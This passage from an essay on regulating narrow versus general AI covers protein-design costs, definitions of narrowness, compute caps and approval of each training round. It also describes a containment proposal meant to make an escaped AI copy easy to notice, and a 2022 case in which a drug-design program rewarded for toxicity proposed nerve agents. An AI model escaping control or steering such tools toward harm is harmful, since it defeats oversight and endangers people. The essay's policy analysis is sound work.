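In another project, Anthropic had Claude design proteins by running specialised models. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, reports that the designs worked for 14 of 15 targets and that 22–35% of the tested proteins attached. Claude followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that explained which tools to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. The run took 12,500 hours on H100 processors, and Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000.

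If an hour on such a processor costs $3, the computing cost $37,500. The hypothetical protein model from the earlier calculation would take about 42,000 processor-hours to train, or about $125,000 at the same price. Excluding salaries and data, training a decent-sized narrow model could cost about as much as testing one batch of its designs.

A laboratory test costs the same whoever designed the protein, so the success rate matters more than the price of the model. A laboratory has to make about nine proteins for each one that works at a success rate of 10.9%, but only about five at 19%. A specialised model with that advantage would quickly pay for itself. Where the success rates are similar, the general model has the financial advantage, because its developer has already paid to train it and can spread the cost over millions of other customers.

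The easiest arrangement may be the one in Horsman's account, where a general model runs the narrow ones. The combined system can plan a whole protein project without anyone having to widen RFdiffusion. This helps narrow systems survive, but it weakens the idea that using them keeps the overall system narrow. General models are also getting better at making narrow tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools.

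### Writing a rule that holds scope fixed

A government that wanted to permit narrow systems and restrict general ones would have to define the difference. For Relins and Birks, a narrow system performs a single, well-defined task, while general-purpose AI is built on large language models and will attempt almost any task a user can describe.

Suppose a company sells police forces a program that accepts only witness statements and returns only summaries, but runs on a general language model. Relins and Birks would call this program general, even though it looks narrow, because they classify systems by the underlying model. They follow a distinction in the EU's AI Act between a model and the systems that contain it. Their classification is also right for the safety case, because the model still has its knowledge of people, and removing a few lines of the company's software would make that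 knowledge available for other jobs.

AlphaProof is harder to classify. By this definition it looks narrow, because it performs one well-defined task, a small program checks every answer, and it accepts no requests in ordinary language. But its network first learned from a huge amount of human-written code and text. The safety case depends on what a system has learned, and this definition considers only what it does. A rule meant to keep systems from learning about people would have to cover training data as well as tasks.

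Rules based on computing power avoid the question of definition for a while. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement to prevent superintelligence relies mainly on limits of this kind. The next table applies a cap of 10²⁴ operations to three invented models, using the same rule of six operations per parameter for each token:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Allowed? |
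|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Yes |
| Larger protein model | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Small general chatbot | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes |

The cap forbids the larger protein model, which is narrow, but allows the small chatbot, which is general. This may be acceptable if the aim is only to prevent superintelligence, since the chatbot is presumably too weak to matter. The protein model would need an exemption, so somebody would still have to define narrowness. Its network would also be large enough to learn much more than proteins, so whoever granted the exemption would want to know about any later training.

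That suggests treating every round of training as a new system that needs its own approval. Inspectors could compare the list of training data with the declared domain and check that the weights in use are the ones they approved. Bagiński and Bullock suggest something similar for high-risk uses, where developers would have to specify the domain, its boundary and how they will stop the system from crossing it. Such a rule could work while the weights stay on a few companies' computers. Once the weights are published, the rule still binds the developer but does little to stop a stranger from downloading the model and retraining it.

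Designers could also make a breach easier to notice. Bagiński and Bullock describe a proposal, which they don't necessarily take seriously, to train a scientific AI only on papers translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI would translate its output into English only when it concerned medical research. An escaped copy would have trouble persuading anyone, and new Sumerian text on the internet would look suspicious.

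A commenter on their post raised the more basic objection that, as progress continues, many groups will soon be able to build dangerous general systems, and persuading the leading laboratories to stay within bounds won't stop the others. Bagiński replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already in wide use, so good bounded systems might weaken the demand for general ones. That hope is reasonable, but protein design is so far a counterexample, since developers of general systems are entering the field even though excellent specialised tools are available.

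### Danger inside the domain

An exemption for narrow AI would be a mistake in some domains, because a system can do great harm within its domain. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed their own drug-design program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The program had no model of people, laboratories or itself, and didn't need one, because the scientists had given it the harmful goal.

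Designing a molecule is still a long way from making and using it. Until recently, running these programs also took expertise, but that obstacle is getting smaller. Horsman thinks the real innovation in Anthropic's project is that people who aren't protein designers can now direct the specialised models in ordinary language, through a general model. This would also help a poisoner. A government could bar the general model from helping with such requests, but it can't recall the specialised models, because they are openly available.

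In biology, misuse of a narrow system can be harder to prevent than misuse of a general one. A company that runs a general model can monitor what customers ask for, close their accounts, and train the model to refuse requests. A small design program on someone's own computer has no information about what the user wants the molecule for, and its developers can't train it to check because it has no model of people or their purposes.
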